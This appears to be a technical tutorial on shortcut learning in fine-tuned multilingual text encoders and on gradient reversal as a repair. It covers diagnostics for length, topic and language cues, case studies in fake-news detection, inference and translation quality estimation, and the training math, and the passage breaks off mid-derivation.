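# Gradient reversal against shortcut learning in fine-tuned multilingual models

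## Shortcuts in fine-tuned multilingual models

A multilingual encoder is a neural network that turns a text in any of about a hundred languages into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers called the text's representation. Developers adapt the encoder to a task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, by training it further on labelled examples, usually from a single dataset and often only in English. The adapted model can score well on that dataset without learning the task, because text length, the fluency of a translation or the language itself may closely match the right answer. Gradient reversal, a technique from research on moving models between data sources, trains the encoder against a second classifier so that such a cue becomes hard to recover from the representation.

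### What a shortcut is

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. In their smallest example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network learned to classify by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes were moved around. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and nothing in the pictures indicates which one the designer intended.

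Suppose a task has two equally common labels and a cue that matches the label in 90% of the training items. A model that always predicts the label from the cue is right 90% of the time without any grasp of the task. It is also right about 90% of the time on a test set split off at random from the same data, because a random split roughly preserves the proportion. A model that has learned the task and reaches 85% accuracy looks worse on this test. On data where the cue and label are unrelated, the cue-based model drops to 50%, while the model that has learned the task stays at 85%. A model that follows the cue on a random half of the items and does the task on the rest falls less, from 87.5% to 67.5%.

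Language models also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues cite BERT, an English encoder from 2018, which was tested on argument comprehension. Detecting the word "not" was enough to beat chance on the test, and BERT's performance fell to chance once researchers removed such cues from the data. Larger datasets do not reliably help, since they usually contain the same regularities.

### Encoders and zero-shot transfer

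Most of the older experiments use one of two encoders, multilingual BERT (mBERT) or XLM-R. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) describes mBERT as a 12-layer network trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages with one shared vocabulary of word pieces. Its input doesn't mark the language, and it isn't trained to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. XLM-R, introduced in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), was trained on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages and comes in sizes of 270 and 550 million parameters. Both models learned by predicting hidden words in running text, a stage called pre-training.

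Next, in fine-tuning, the developer adds a task head, a small classifier or regressor, on top of the encoder and adjusts both on labelled examples. In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, those examples are all in one language and the model is then used in another. This can work very well. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, and it labelled Hindi, which uses Devanagari script, with 91% accuracy. Accuracy from English to Japanese was only 49%, and they suspect the reason is word order.

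"Zero-shot" means only that fine-tuning uses no task labels in the target language; the encoder still needs pre-training text in that language. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports results for a compact encoder whose pre-training text contained no Thai. On a three-way inference task, it scored 84.7% in English and 33.9% in Thai, which is about chance. Removing a cue during fine-tuning cannot give the encoder the knowledge of Thai it lacks, so a failure like this one should not count as evidence of a shortcut.

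mBERT is now largely a historical model. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *mmBERT*, report that it has fallen out of general use while XLM-R remains ubiquitous. Their own encoder, with text from more than 1,800 languages, raised average accuracy on that inference task to 77.1%, from 74.6% for the smaller XLM-R. The overview of the field in *NeoMME* (2026) also covers encoders that developers make by converting text-generating models. Findings about mBERT still show how a method behaves, but they are weak forecasts for these newer encoders.

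### Two tasks and their scores

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave". This pair comes from XNLI (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), the standard multilingual test set. Crowd workers wrote 7,500 English pairs, professional translators translated them into 14 other languages, and the translations kept the English labels. The workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, so random guessing is correct about one third of the time.

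In natural language inference, the label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, but a model can often use a partial-input shortcut and guess the label from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), a simple word-counting classifier that received no premises reached 67.0% on SNLI, an English dataset, and between 52% and 54% on its successor MultiNLI. Crowd workers tend to use the same words when they write contradictions, and these cues remain after translation. Conneau and colleagues found a version of "no", "not" or "never" among the two strongest cues for contradiction in every XNLI language. A shortcut learned in English can therefore raise a model's score in Swahili, and a good zero-shot score on XNLI does not rule it out. Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases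 in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI test items and 88% on items that GPT-4 had written.

Translation quality estimation is the task of predicting a score for how good a machine translation is, given the source sentence but no reference translation. For *MLQE-PE*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected quality scores for eleven language pairs. At least three professional translators rated each sentence from 0 to 100. For example, a Chinese translation that mistook the bars of a cage for a pub scored 33. The dataset also records how much editing each translation needed, and some studies predict the amount of editing instead of the rating.

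Three measurements recur in what follows.

- **Macro F1** scores a classifier. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the items given that label deserve it) and recall (how many of the deserving items got it). Macro F1 is the plain average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.
- **Pearson's r** scores a regressor. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions $x_i$ and true values $y_i$ follow a straight line:

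$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

- **A probe** is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on an encoder's frozen representations to find out whether some property, such as the language, can be read from them.

Quality estimation also has partial-input shortcuts. In *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019) used mBERT's vectors to predict editing effort for English–German translations. They got r = 0.42 with both source and translation, 0.35 with the translation alone and 0.36 with the source alone, although judging whether a translation is faithful requires both.

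Researchers usually compute r separately for each language pair, and the values vary widely. In *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026), XLM-R fine-tuned on each pair's own data reached 0.84 for Romanian–English and 0.29 for English–Chinese.

### Two aims that look alike

Developers use gradient reversal both to remove shortcuts and to align languages, and papers often conflate the two. Removing a shortcut means stopping the model from using a cue that predicts the label in training. Aligning languages means making representations similar across languages, so that a task head trained on English works on Thai. The two purposes are easy to tell apart when the cue is text length, but when the cue is the language itself, they use the same adversary and the same code and differ only in the data.

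Language is a shortcut when the label distribution differs between languages in the training data and that difference does not hold where the model is used. In English-only fine-tuning, every labelled example is in the same language, so language cannot help the model predict the label. Language cannot be a shortcut in XNLI's translated training sets either, because each label appears equally often in every language. In both cases, language is only a difference between domains, which are sources of data whose differences the model should ignore.

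Quality estimation is another matter. In the data of Fomicheva and colleagues the average rating runs from 82.6 for English–German down to 36.5 for Nepali–English. Suppose a model ignores the sentences, recognises the language pair and outputs that pair's average. Suppose also that ratings within each pair have a standard deviation of 20 points. The averages of the ten pairs in their table have a standard deviation of about 12.5, so over the pooled data, with equal numbers per pair, the model gets

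$$r = \frac{12.5}{\sqrt{12.5^2 + 20^2}} \approx 0.53$$

and within any single pair it gets nothing at all, because its output never changes. The regularity behind this score is real, but it belongs to the particular translation systems in the dataset. Give Nepali a better system and the rule will mark good translations down. Preparation of the labels matters here as well. Fomicheva and colleagues rescaled every annotator's ratings by that annotator's own mean and spread, and where an annotator worked on only one language pair this takes out most of the difference between pairs before training begins.

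Recent evidence suggests that trained scorers respond to language even when quality is held fixed. *XQ-MEval* (2026) planted equal numbers of serious errors in translations from English into nine languages, then scored them with nine automatic metrics, some of which use no reference. Translations of equal quality received different scores in different languages. A language shortcut would produce this pattern, but so would a metric that is simply less accurate on Lao than on French, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

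Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Shortcut Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models on sentence pairs that always had one central language on one side. If that language is English, every French sentence in training is translated into English, so the model can ignore the tag that names the target language. The English-centred model produced the wrong language 36% of the time on pairs it had not trained on, such as French to German. The figure was 95% when training started from a pre-trained model, and nearly all of the wrong-language output was English.

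The two aims should also affect test scores differently. Removing a shortcut should lower the score on test data that resemble the training data, because the cue helped the model there. In the 90% example, a fall to 85% could be a complete success. Aligning languages should leave the English score about the same and raise the others, so a drop in English after an attempt at alignment is a loss that the removal of a shortcut doesn't explain.

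### Language confusion and language neutrality

An adversary that tries to identify the language measures something slightly different from alignment, even when alignment is the aim. Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues (2021), in *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning*, distinguish language neutrality from language confusion. A representation has language neutrality if a text and its translation get the same or nearly the same vector. It has language confusion if the language cannot be identified from the vector. A language adversary enforces confusion, which is the weaker requirement.

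A toy encoder shows the gap. It reduces each hotel review to a single number, and half the reviews in each language are favourable.

| Review | Representation | Verdict of a head trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| English, favourable | +1 | favourable |
| English, unfavourable | −1 | unfavourable |
| Swahili, favourable | −1 | unfavourable |
| Swahili, unfavourable | +1 | favourable |

Half of the English reviews sit at +1 and half at −1, and the same holds for Swahili. The representations have the same distribution in both languages, a property called invariance, so no probe can identify the language better than chance. Yet every review sits at the opposite point from its translation, so the English-trained head gets every Swahili review wrong. The adversary's loss is the same for this arrangement as for the correct one, and English labels do not constrain where the Swahili reviews go.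 Only Swahili labels, translated sentence pairs or a good starting point from pre-training can favor the correct arrangement.

Zero-shot transfer needs neutrality. When they introduced XNLI, Conneau and colleagues argued that if an English sentence and its translation get nearby vectors, a classifier trained on the English vectors will also work on those from other languages. Neutrality guarantees confusion only if the vectors are identical and the content matches across languages. If every Swahili vector is shifted slightly from its English counterpart, always in the same direction, the shift may not affect the head's predictions, but a linear probe can easily detect it. An encoder that maps every text to one point satisfies both definitions but is useless, so neither property means much without the task score.

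The gap also appears in a real encoder. When Libovický and colleagues trained mBERT against language classifiers, a probe's accuracy at identifying the language fell from 92% to 23%, while the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour in another language was their translation fell from 78% to 76%.

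## Finding the cue and deciding whether to remove it

Before training starts, a developer has to decide which cue gradient reversal should remove from the encoder. Removing a cue is worthwhile only if the cue predicts the label in the training data and the fine-tuned model relies on it. Many cues predict the label without the model using them.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MultiNLI, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears as when it doesn't. That number describes the dataset, so it is the same for every model trained on it, but models differ in which cues they rely on. Of ten cues in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar English encoder, on six. On sentiment data, the same procedure found cues that correlated with the label but none that the model used, and training against those cues did not help.

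### Checks to run first

The easiest check is to compare the cue across classes, for example the mean and median length of the items with each label. Training a small classifier on the cue alone is more informative, because its accuracy shows how well a model can predict the labels using only the shortcut.

When the input has two parts, developers can also hide one of them, as in the hypothesis-only tests on inference data. A high score shows that a model could ignore the hidden part, but not that a model given the whole input does. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested models on edited items that partial-input models fail by design, and models that saw the whole input got most of them right. A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because some trivial patterns only show up when both parts are visible. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber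 (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets with such patterns and then found similar ones in SNLI, where a hypothesis-only model that also received a few trivial patterns from the premise solved 15% of the items that earlier work had classed as hard.

Another check is to train on one dataset and test on a second from different sources, then swap them. If only one dataset contains the cue, the score should drop more for the model trained on that dataset. A drop is still ambiguous, because the two datasets usually also differ in topic, style and labelling. Counting how often the model predicts each label helps. If the model gives almost every item in a balanced test set the same label, it is no longer distinguishing the classes, which an average score can hide.

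Changing only the cue gives stronger evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava first take items where the cue is present but the true label differs from the cue's usual label, and check whether the model predicts the usual label more often than it does without the cue. A language model then makes a small edit that removes the cue but keeps the meaning. If the predicted probability of the cue's usual label falls reliably, the model was using the cue.

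In *Relevant for the Right Reasons?*, Mao, Plank and Litschko (2025) designed a similar test for multilingual rerankers, models that choose which of two passages better answers a query. The suspected cue was word overlap between query and passage, so they rewrote passages to remove the shared keywords, then counted how many correct choices stayed correct and how many wrong ones became correct.

### Article length in Urdu fake news

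In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) used several of these checks but made no targeted edit. He fine-tuned the smaller XLM-R on Ax-to-Grind, a corpus of 10,083 Urdu news items, half of them fake. The fake items average 117 words and the real ones 35. The model reached a macro F1 of 0.929 on held-out items from the same corpus. Haroon then tested it on Notri-Fact, a second Urdu corpus of 13,388 items, about half of them fake, where both classes average 160 to 170 words. The model labeled 13,350 of these items (99.7%) fake. A model trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind reached a macro F1 of 0.771. Haroon concludes that the model trained on Ax-to-Grind had learned to treat long articles as fake, and therefore labeled nearly everything in Notri-Fact fake.

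The collapse is real, but the score reported for it is wrong. Haroon gives a macro F1 of 0.005 alongside an accuracy of 0.501, and these cannot both be true. Take a model that always answers "fake" on balanced data. For the fake class its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, and for the real class F1 is zero, so

$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} + 0\right) = \frac{1}{3}$$

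No classifier that gets half of a balanced test set right can score lower than this. The 0.005 appears to be the F1 of the real class alone. An accuracy of 0.501 implies that about 17 of the 38 "real" predictions were correct, which gives $2 \times 17 / (38 + 6{,}677) \approx 0.005$ for that class. The F1 of the fake class is about 0.667, so the true macro F1 is about 0.34.

Haroon argues that an ordinary failure to generalise would give an F1 near 0.50, and that only a single rule unrelated to meaning could produce 0.005. A macro F1 of 0.34 shows that the output was nearly constant, but not which property of the text made it so.

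Haroon tested the length explanation by cutting every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words, retraining, and testing again on Ax-to-Grind. Macro F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. But the cut was weak, because the median article has 39 tokens (words or pieces of words), so most were already under 50 words, and a typical real article of 35 words is still shorter than a fake one cut to 50. The small drop suggests that the corpus contains plenty of other evidence about the label, but that evidence could come from the task itself or from another cue. Haroon did not run the retrained model on Notri-Fact, so it is not known whether the cut prevents the collapse.

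The source of the articles is a serious rival explanation. *Ax-to-Grind Urdu* (Harris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took its real items from the websites of newspapers and news channels, and its fake ones from crowdsourcing, captions of fake videos and images, and other websites, including fact-checking sites. A model could learn to recognise newspaper prose and label everything else fake. Notri-Fact also joins each headline to its article and has more cricket and entertainment news, so format and topic changed along with length.

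Haroon's other experiments, on English fake news and sarcasm, make length seem less likely to be a general cause. All scores below are as he reports them.

| Trained on | Average words by class | Tested on | Reported F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | 117 fake, 35 real | Notri-Fact | 0.005 | 0.501 |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | about 170 fake, 160 real | Ax-to-Grind | 0.771 | 0.773 |
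| WELFake (English news) | 893 fake, 679 real | ISOT | 0.006 | 0.500 |
| ISOT (English news) | 429 fake, 395 real | WELFake | 0.251 | 0.501 |
| TweetEval (tweets) | 13.8 ironic, 13.7 not | Sarcasm Corpus V2 | 0.004 | 0.500 |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | 41.6 sarcastic, 55.8 not | TweetEval | 0.642 | 0.640 |

Ironic and ordinary tweets are equally long, so a model trained on them had no length difference to learn, but it collapsed as well. Haroon also writes that a technical error prevented this run, so the reported result may not be reliable. The forum posts do differ in length by class, and the model trained on them transferred fairly well. On English news, XLM-R read only the first 256 tokens of each article, which hid most of the difference in length, since the average article had 1,127 tokens in WELFake and 558 in ISOT. For ISOT, Haroon points to the publisher as the cue, because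 every real article comes from Reuters.

Two small experiments would test whether length caused the collapse in the Urdu case. The first is to cut the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words and run the existing model on them; if length was the cause, many predictions should switch to "real". The second is to train on Ax-to-Grind items of matched length and test on Notri-Fact. Haroon leaves adversarial training against length to future work, and it would be premature before these tests. If the model's predictions actually depend on which newspaper an article came from, an adversary trained on length would remove the wrong cue.

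### Length in quality estimation

The evidence of a length shortcut is stronger in translation quality estimation, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Penalizing Length*, varied length while holding quality fixed. They used professional translations from English into ten languages and assumed these had no errors. For each document, they scored the first segment (one or two sentences), then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. An unbiased metric would give every passage the same perfect score.

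All four metrics gave lower scores as the passages grew. From one segment to five, scores on a 100-point scale fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24 and 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi, both trained regressors, and by 1.7 to 8.5 for two judges built on Google's Gemini models. Larger models were less affected by length. Across three sizes of MetricX-24, the error predicted for five flawless segments rose by 4.16 points in the smallest and 1.47 in the largest.

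In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini rephrase translations and kept the shortest and longest version of each. People checked that both versions were valid. On average, the metrics scored the shorter version higher in 55% to 64% of cases, whereas an unbiased metric would do so in 50%. The rate varied widely between languages. Among pairs that differed in length by at least 2.5%, MetricX-24 scored the shorter version higher 71% of the time for translations into Arabic and 45% for Hindi, with a little over 100 pairs in each language.

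However, length is partly a legitimate cue here, because the scoring scheme subtracts 4 points for a minor error and 20 for a major one, and a longer text has more room for errors. Zhang and colleagues found that longer passages less often get a perfect score from human raters. MetricX-24's drop of 4 to 8 points over four added segments equals a quarter to a half of a minor error per segment. Unless a segment is certain to be flawless, the best estimate of its score includes some deduction, and these deductions add up. Zhang and colleagues consider the drops too large for this explanation, especially for the Gemini judges, but they don't estimate how large the accumulated effect should be.

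Their repair changes the target. Let $R(x,h)$ be the error rating of translation $h$ for source $x$, and $|h|$ the length of the translation. They trained MetricX to predict errors per unit of length, the error density, and multiplied by the length afterwards:

$$D(x,h) = \frac{R(x,h)}{|h|}, \qquad \hat{R}(x,h) = \hat{D}(x,h)\,|h|$$

After this change, the distribution of predicted densities was nearly the same for passages of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, as it is for human ratings. Scores on error-free text also fell less once passages had more than three segments. Some bias remained, possibly because any small density the model predicts for flawless text is multiplied by length, so the penalty still grows. But the method preserves the legitimate link between length and penalty, since a translation that is twice as long with the same error density gets twice the penalty. An adversary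 trained to remove information about length would also work against that link.

### Topic and translation artefacts

Topic is harder to measure than length because datasets rarely label it. In *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that distinguish text written in German from text translated into German from Spanish. They used 42,000 paragraphs from the European Parliament, half written in German and half translated. Earlier work had found that a BERT classifier for this task relied on place names, because the translated speeches mention Spain more often.

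To measure how much topic reveals, Borah and colleagues sorted the paragraphs into topics without looking at the labels, then gave each topic the label of its majority. If topic $k$ contains $o_k$ originals and $t_k$ translations, and there are $M$ paragraphs in all, the share this rule gets right is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_k \max(o_k, t_k)$$

The best result was 0.62, with 207 topics. They call this a "topic floor" and propose it as the baseline for the task in place of 0.50. Some of the excess over 0.50 is due to chance, since even a random grouping into 207 equal topics would give about 0.53. The measure also covers only topics that the clustering method can find. Still, it is an easy way to measure a cue that nobody has labelled.

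The classifier, a fine-tuned mBERT, reached 0.92, so topic as measured here can account for only part of its performance. When Borah and colleagues replaced the names of people, places and organisations with general tags, accuracy fell to about 0.89. Their name-finder missed many names, so the full effect may be larger. A separate model given only parts of speech still reached 0.78, so grammar alone provides much of the real signal. Masking names is much simpler than using an adversary, and it directly measures how many points of accuracy depended on the names.

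Translation can also change a cue between training and testing. XNLI's translators translated premises and hypotheses separately, so a word that appears in both English sentences may become two different words in Greek. Inference models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, so they predict it less often when translation reduces the overlap. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) reports that the larger XLM-R, trained on the original English data, predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% on average in the other fourteen languages. The true share is 33.3% in every language.

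Artetxe and colleagues then retrained the model on English text machine-translated into Finnish and back, again one sentence at a time. The share of entailment predictions in the other languages rose to 33.1%, and average accuracy across all fifteen languages from 81.0% to 83.2%. To test whether the model had become better at the task, they collected new items written in Spanish. The retrained model did no better on these (80.8% against 81.0%) but did better on professional English translations of the same items (78.8% against 77.5%), so the gain was specific to translated text. On English tests designed to expose particular weaknesses, retraining raised accuracy on items with misleading word overlap from 67.3% to 76.7% but lowered accuracy on antonyms from 78.4% to 60.6%.

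Adjusting the three output thresholds until the predicted shares matched the true ones raised average accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4% without changing the encoder. Part of the gap in the fourteen lower-scoring languages is therefore unrelated to how sharply the encoder separates languages, though a developer who saw only the scores might blame that separation and train the encoder against a language adversary. The adjustment requires knowing the true shares in each language, so it is more useful for diagnosing the gap than for closing it.

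Mao and colleagues tried to weaken the same kind of cue in rerankers by training on queries and passages in which they had translated about half the words into other languages. Compared with training on English, this raised the average score for ranking across languages only from 52.7 to 53.4, and lowered the average for ranking within one language from 62.7 to 59.3. The score is 100 times the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. Changing the data is often simpler than changing the training method, but it can fail to help or make results worse.

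### Language as a cue

Changing the data worked well for the translation models of Wang and colleagues, which often produced their central language regardless of the language requested. The researchers found that this shortcut mostly develops late in training. In the English-centred model without pre-training, the share of wrong-language output on language pairs it had not been trained on fell to 20% after 600 steps, then rose to a final 36%.

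They therefore trained as before for the first 90,000 steps, then dropped every example that translates into the central language for the last 10,000. Averaged over six datasets, each with a different central language, wrong-language output on untrained pairs fell from 59.3% to 2.3% for pre-trained models and from 13.9% to 1.2% for those without pre-training. Translation quality on the trained pairs hardly changed. For pre-trained models the removal has to be complete, since keeping even 0.1% of these examples in the final phase undid almost all of the benefit.

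Classifiers also easily learn to sort text by language. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small text-generating model, on data in which two features always occurred together, such as Spanish computer code in one class and English prose in the other. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted them by language. The researchers repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength score, using the gap between two scores to predict which feature the model would follow. The predictions were correct for 92% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Language was among the strongest features, along with leetspeak, in which digits replace letters.

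These results come from one pair of languages and from data in which the cue matched the label perfectly, so they don't establish that XLM-R would behave the same way on a multilingual dataset with a weaker match. People designed the experiments, but an AI system did much of the work, and the researchers did not review its code in detail. The results still suggest that when language matches the label in the training data, a developer should expect the model to use language to predict the label until a test shows otherwise.

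A probe does not test whether the task head uses language, because language is usually easy to read from a multilingual encoder either way. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026), a linear classifier identified which of 13 languages a caption was in with 99.8% accuracy, against 7.7% by chance. In the Qwen experiments, the ranking of features by how strongly a probe followed them only loosely matched the ranking from fine-tuning (correlation 0.63).

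### Choosing a repair

Once a developer has evidence that the model relies on a cue, four questions decide whether gradient reversal is a sensible repair.

1. **Does every training item have a label for the cue?** The adversary needs something to predict. Length costs nothing to label and language very little. Topic requires a clustering step, and the adversary inherits its mistakes. Labelling the source requires records from whoever collected the data. Some cues, such as the fluency that lets a model score a translation without its source, have no ready label and call for a different kind of adversary.

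2. **Does the cue carry legitimate information about the answer?** The length of an Urdu article probably says little about whether it is true, but the length of a translation says something about how many errors it contains. Removing a cue of the second kind can damage the task itself, so it is better to redefine the target, as Zhang and colleagues did, than to hide the cue.

3. **Are there training examples where the cue and the label disagree?** In 10,000 items with a 90% match there are 1,000 such examples, and with a 99.9% match there are 10. If there are none, the data cannot distinguish the shortcut from the task, and an encoder that loses the cue loses the label with it. The developer should collect counterexamples first. In the Qwen experiments, the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the data. Adding one of the two missing combinations, for example English code,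 made the model classify the other one correctly in 69% of pairs. It tended to fail when the unwanted feature was much stronger than the intended one.

4. **Would a change to the data or the target be simpler?** Developers can match the classes on length, mask names, divide the target by length or drop the offending examples late in training. With a text-generating model they can also describe the intended feature in the prompt, which in the Qwen experiments usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it. None of these needs a second classifier or a reversal strength to tune, and a developer can test each one by training the model again.

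Gradient reversal makes most sense when developers can label a cue but cannot edit it out of the text, and when the data contains enough counterexamples. Language often meets these conditions, because developers cannot mask the language of a sentence, and translating all the training data into one language introduces new artefacts.

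## How gradient reversal trains a model to ignore a cue

A neural network learns by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Backpropagation works backward through the layers to compute each parameter's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. Training then moves each parameter a small step against its gradient. If a layer flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation, the layers below it learn to raise the loss.

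*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) uses gradient reversal to train a classifier for two image domains when only one has labelled images. A network trained on plain handwritten digits recognised 57.5% of digits blended into colour photographs. Adding gradient reversal raised this to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on labelled blended digits. The method did not help a network trained on handwritten digits to read photographed house numbers.

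### Two heads and one reversed gradient

The encoder $f$ turns an input $x$ into a representation $h$. The task head predicts the label $y$ from $h$, and the adversary predicts the cue $c$ from the same $h$. Each has its own loss, $L_y$ and $L_d$, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. With $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ for the parameters of the encoder, task head and adversary, the objective is

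$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\;\; L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y) \;-\; \lambda\, L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

The adversary appears only in the second term. Maximising $-\lambda L_d$ is the same as minimising $L_d$, so the adversary learns to predict the cue as well as it can. The encoder has to keep the task loss low and the adversary's loss high, and the reversal strength λ sets the balance. Ganin and Lempitsky look for a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing its own parameters alone. With learning rate μ, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters in its subscript, the updates are

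$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\,(\nabla_{\theta_f} L_y - \lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_f} L_d),\qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\,\nabla_{\theta_y} L_y,\qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\,\nabla_{\theta_d} L_d$$

Only the $-\lambda$ in the first rule differs from ordinary training with two heads. The gradient reversal layer $R$ puts it there. It sits between the encoder and the adversary, has no trainable parameters, and follows one rule in each direction:

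$$\text{forward: } R(h) = h \qquad\qquad \text{backward: } \frac{dR}{dh} = -\lambda I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. No real function satisfies both rules, since a function that returns its input has derivative 1, but deep learning libraries let developers define the two passes separately. One training step then looks like this:

```
h      = encoder(x)                          # every item in the batch
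loss_y = cross_entropy(task_head(h), y)      # items with a task label
loss_d = cross_entropy(adversary(R(h)), c)   # items with a cue label
backpropagate(loss_y + loss_d)
update encoder, task_head, adversary         # ordinary descent for all three
```

Each item normally has both a task label and a cue label when the method is used to remove a shortcut. When it is used to align languages, task labels may be available only for the English items, but the adversary still trains on items in all languages. After training, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the encoder and task head. The method works with text encoders without changes. *Multilingual Multiword Expression Identification Using Lateral Inhibition and Domain Adaptation* (Avram, Barbu Mititelu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same three update rules, with mBERT as the encoder and the language of the text as the cue.

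The code adds the two losses because the reversal layer already flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. The objective in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), the longer paper that most later work cites, has both a reversal layer and a minus sign in front of the adversary's loss. Minimizing it as printed would train the adversary to get the cue wrong, and the two signs would cancel for the encoder, training it to make the cue easier to read. The update rules in that paper are correct, and so is the objective in the earlier paper.

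### A worked update

Suppose the encoder produces a single number, $h = a\,m + b\,s$, where $m$ is a meaning cue that determines the task label and $s$ is a surface cue. Each cue is either 1 or −1, and the encoder's weights start at $a = b = 1$. Both heads are logistic with a weight of 1, so each predicts that its label is 1 with probability $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$. The heads stay fixed for now, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient of each head's loss with respect to $h$ is the predicted probability minus the true label.

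For an item with $m = 1$ and $s = -1$, the task label is 1 and the cue label is 0. Then $h = 0$ and both heads predict 0.5. The task gradient at $h$ is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, and the adversary's is $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$, which becomes −0.5 after reversal with λ = 1. Multiplying a gradient at $h$ by $m$ gives the gradient for $a$, and multiplying it by $s$ gives the gradient for $b$.

| Item | Task gradient at h | Reversed cue gradient at h | Ordinary training | With λ = 1 |
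|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, s = −1 (labels 1 and 0) | −0.50 | −0.50 | a = 1.05, b = 0.95 | a = 1.10, b = 0.90 |
| m = 1, s = 1 (labels 1 and 1) | −0.12 | +0.12 | a = 1.01, b = 1.01 | a = 1.00, b = 1.00 |

The reversed gradient doubles a correction that ordinary training was already making on items where the cue and the label disagree. On items where they agree, the encoder cannot make the label easier to predict without also making the cue easier to predict, so the label gradient and the reversed cue gradient cancel and the encoder's weights do not change.

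Now suppose the cue matches the label in 90% of the items. The average change in each weight per item depends on λ:

| λ | Change in a (meaning) | Change in b (surface) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.016 | +0.006 |
| 1 | +0.010 | −0.010 |
| 3 | −0.001 | −0.041 |

Ordinary training strengthens both weights, so the model learns the shortcut along with the task. With λ = 1, it learns the task and loses the shortcut. With λ = 3, the many items where cue and label agree push both weights down, and they outweigh the few that support the meaning cue, so the encoder starts to lose the task as well. If the cue matched the label in 99.9% of items, the average changes with λ = 1 would shrink to ±0.0001, and the weights would barely change for most of the training.

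This example is unrealistic because the adversary is fixed. The encoder would keep lowering $b$ past zero, and the cue would become as readable as before but with the opposite sign. An adversary that kept learning would flip the sign of its own weight, which would push $b$ back towards zero, so the method depends on the adversary keeping up with the encoder.

### The bound behind the method

The theoretical case for gradient reversal is about moving between domains. It rests on a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. Suppose a classifier η has seen $n$ labelled items from a source domain $S$ and $n$ unlabelled ones from a target domain $T$. In the form that Ganin and colleagues give, its error rate on the target domain satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

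$$R_T(\eta) \;\le\; \hat R_S(\eta) + \hat d_{\mathcal H}(S,T) + \beta + \sqrt{\tfrac{4}{n}\left(v\ln\tfrac{2en}{v}+\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}\right)} + 4\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\left(v\ln\tfrac{2n}{v}+\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}\right)}$$

The first term, $\hat R_S(\eta)$, is the error rate on the labelled source items, which ordinary training reduces.

The second term measures how well the available classifiers $\mathcal H$ can tell the two domains apart. Its exact version is

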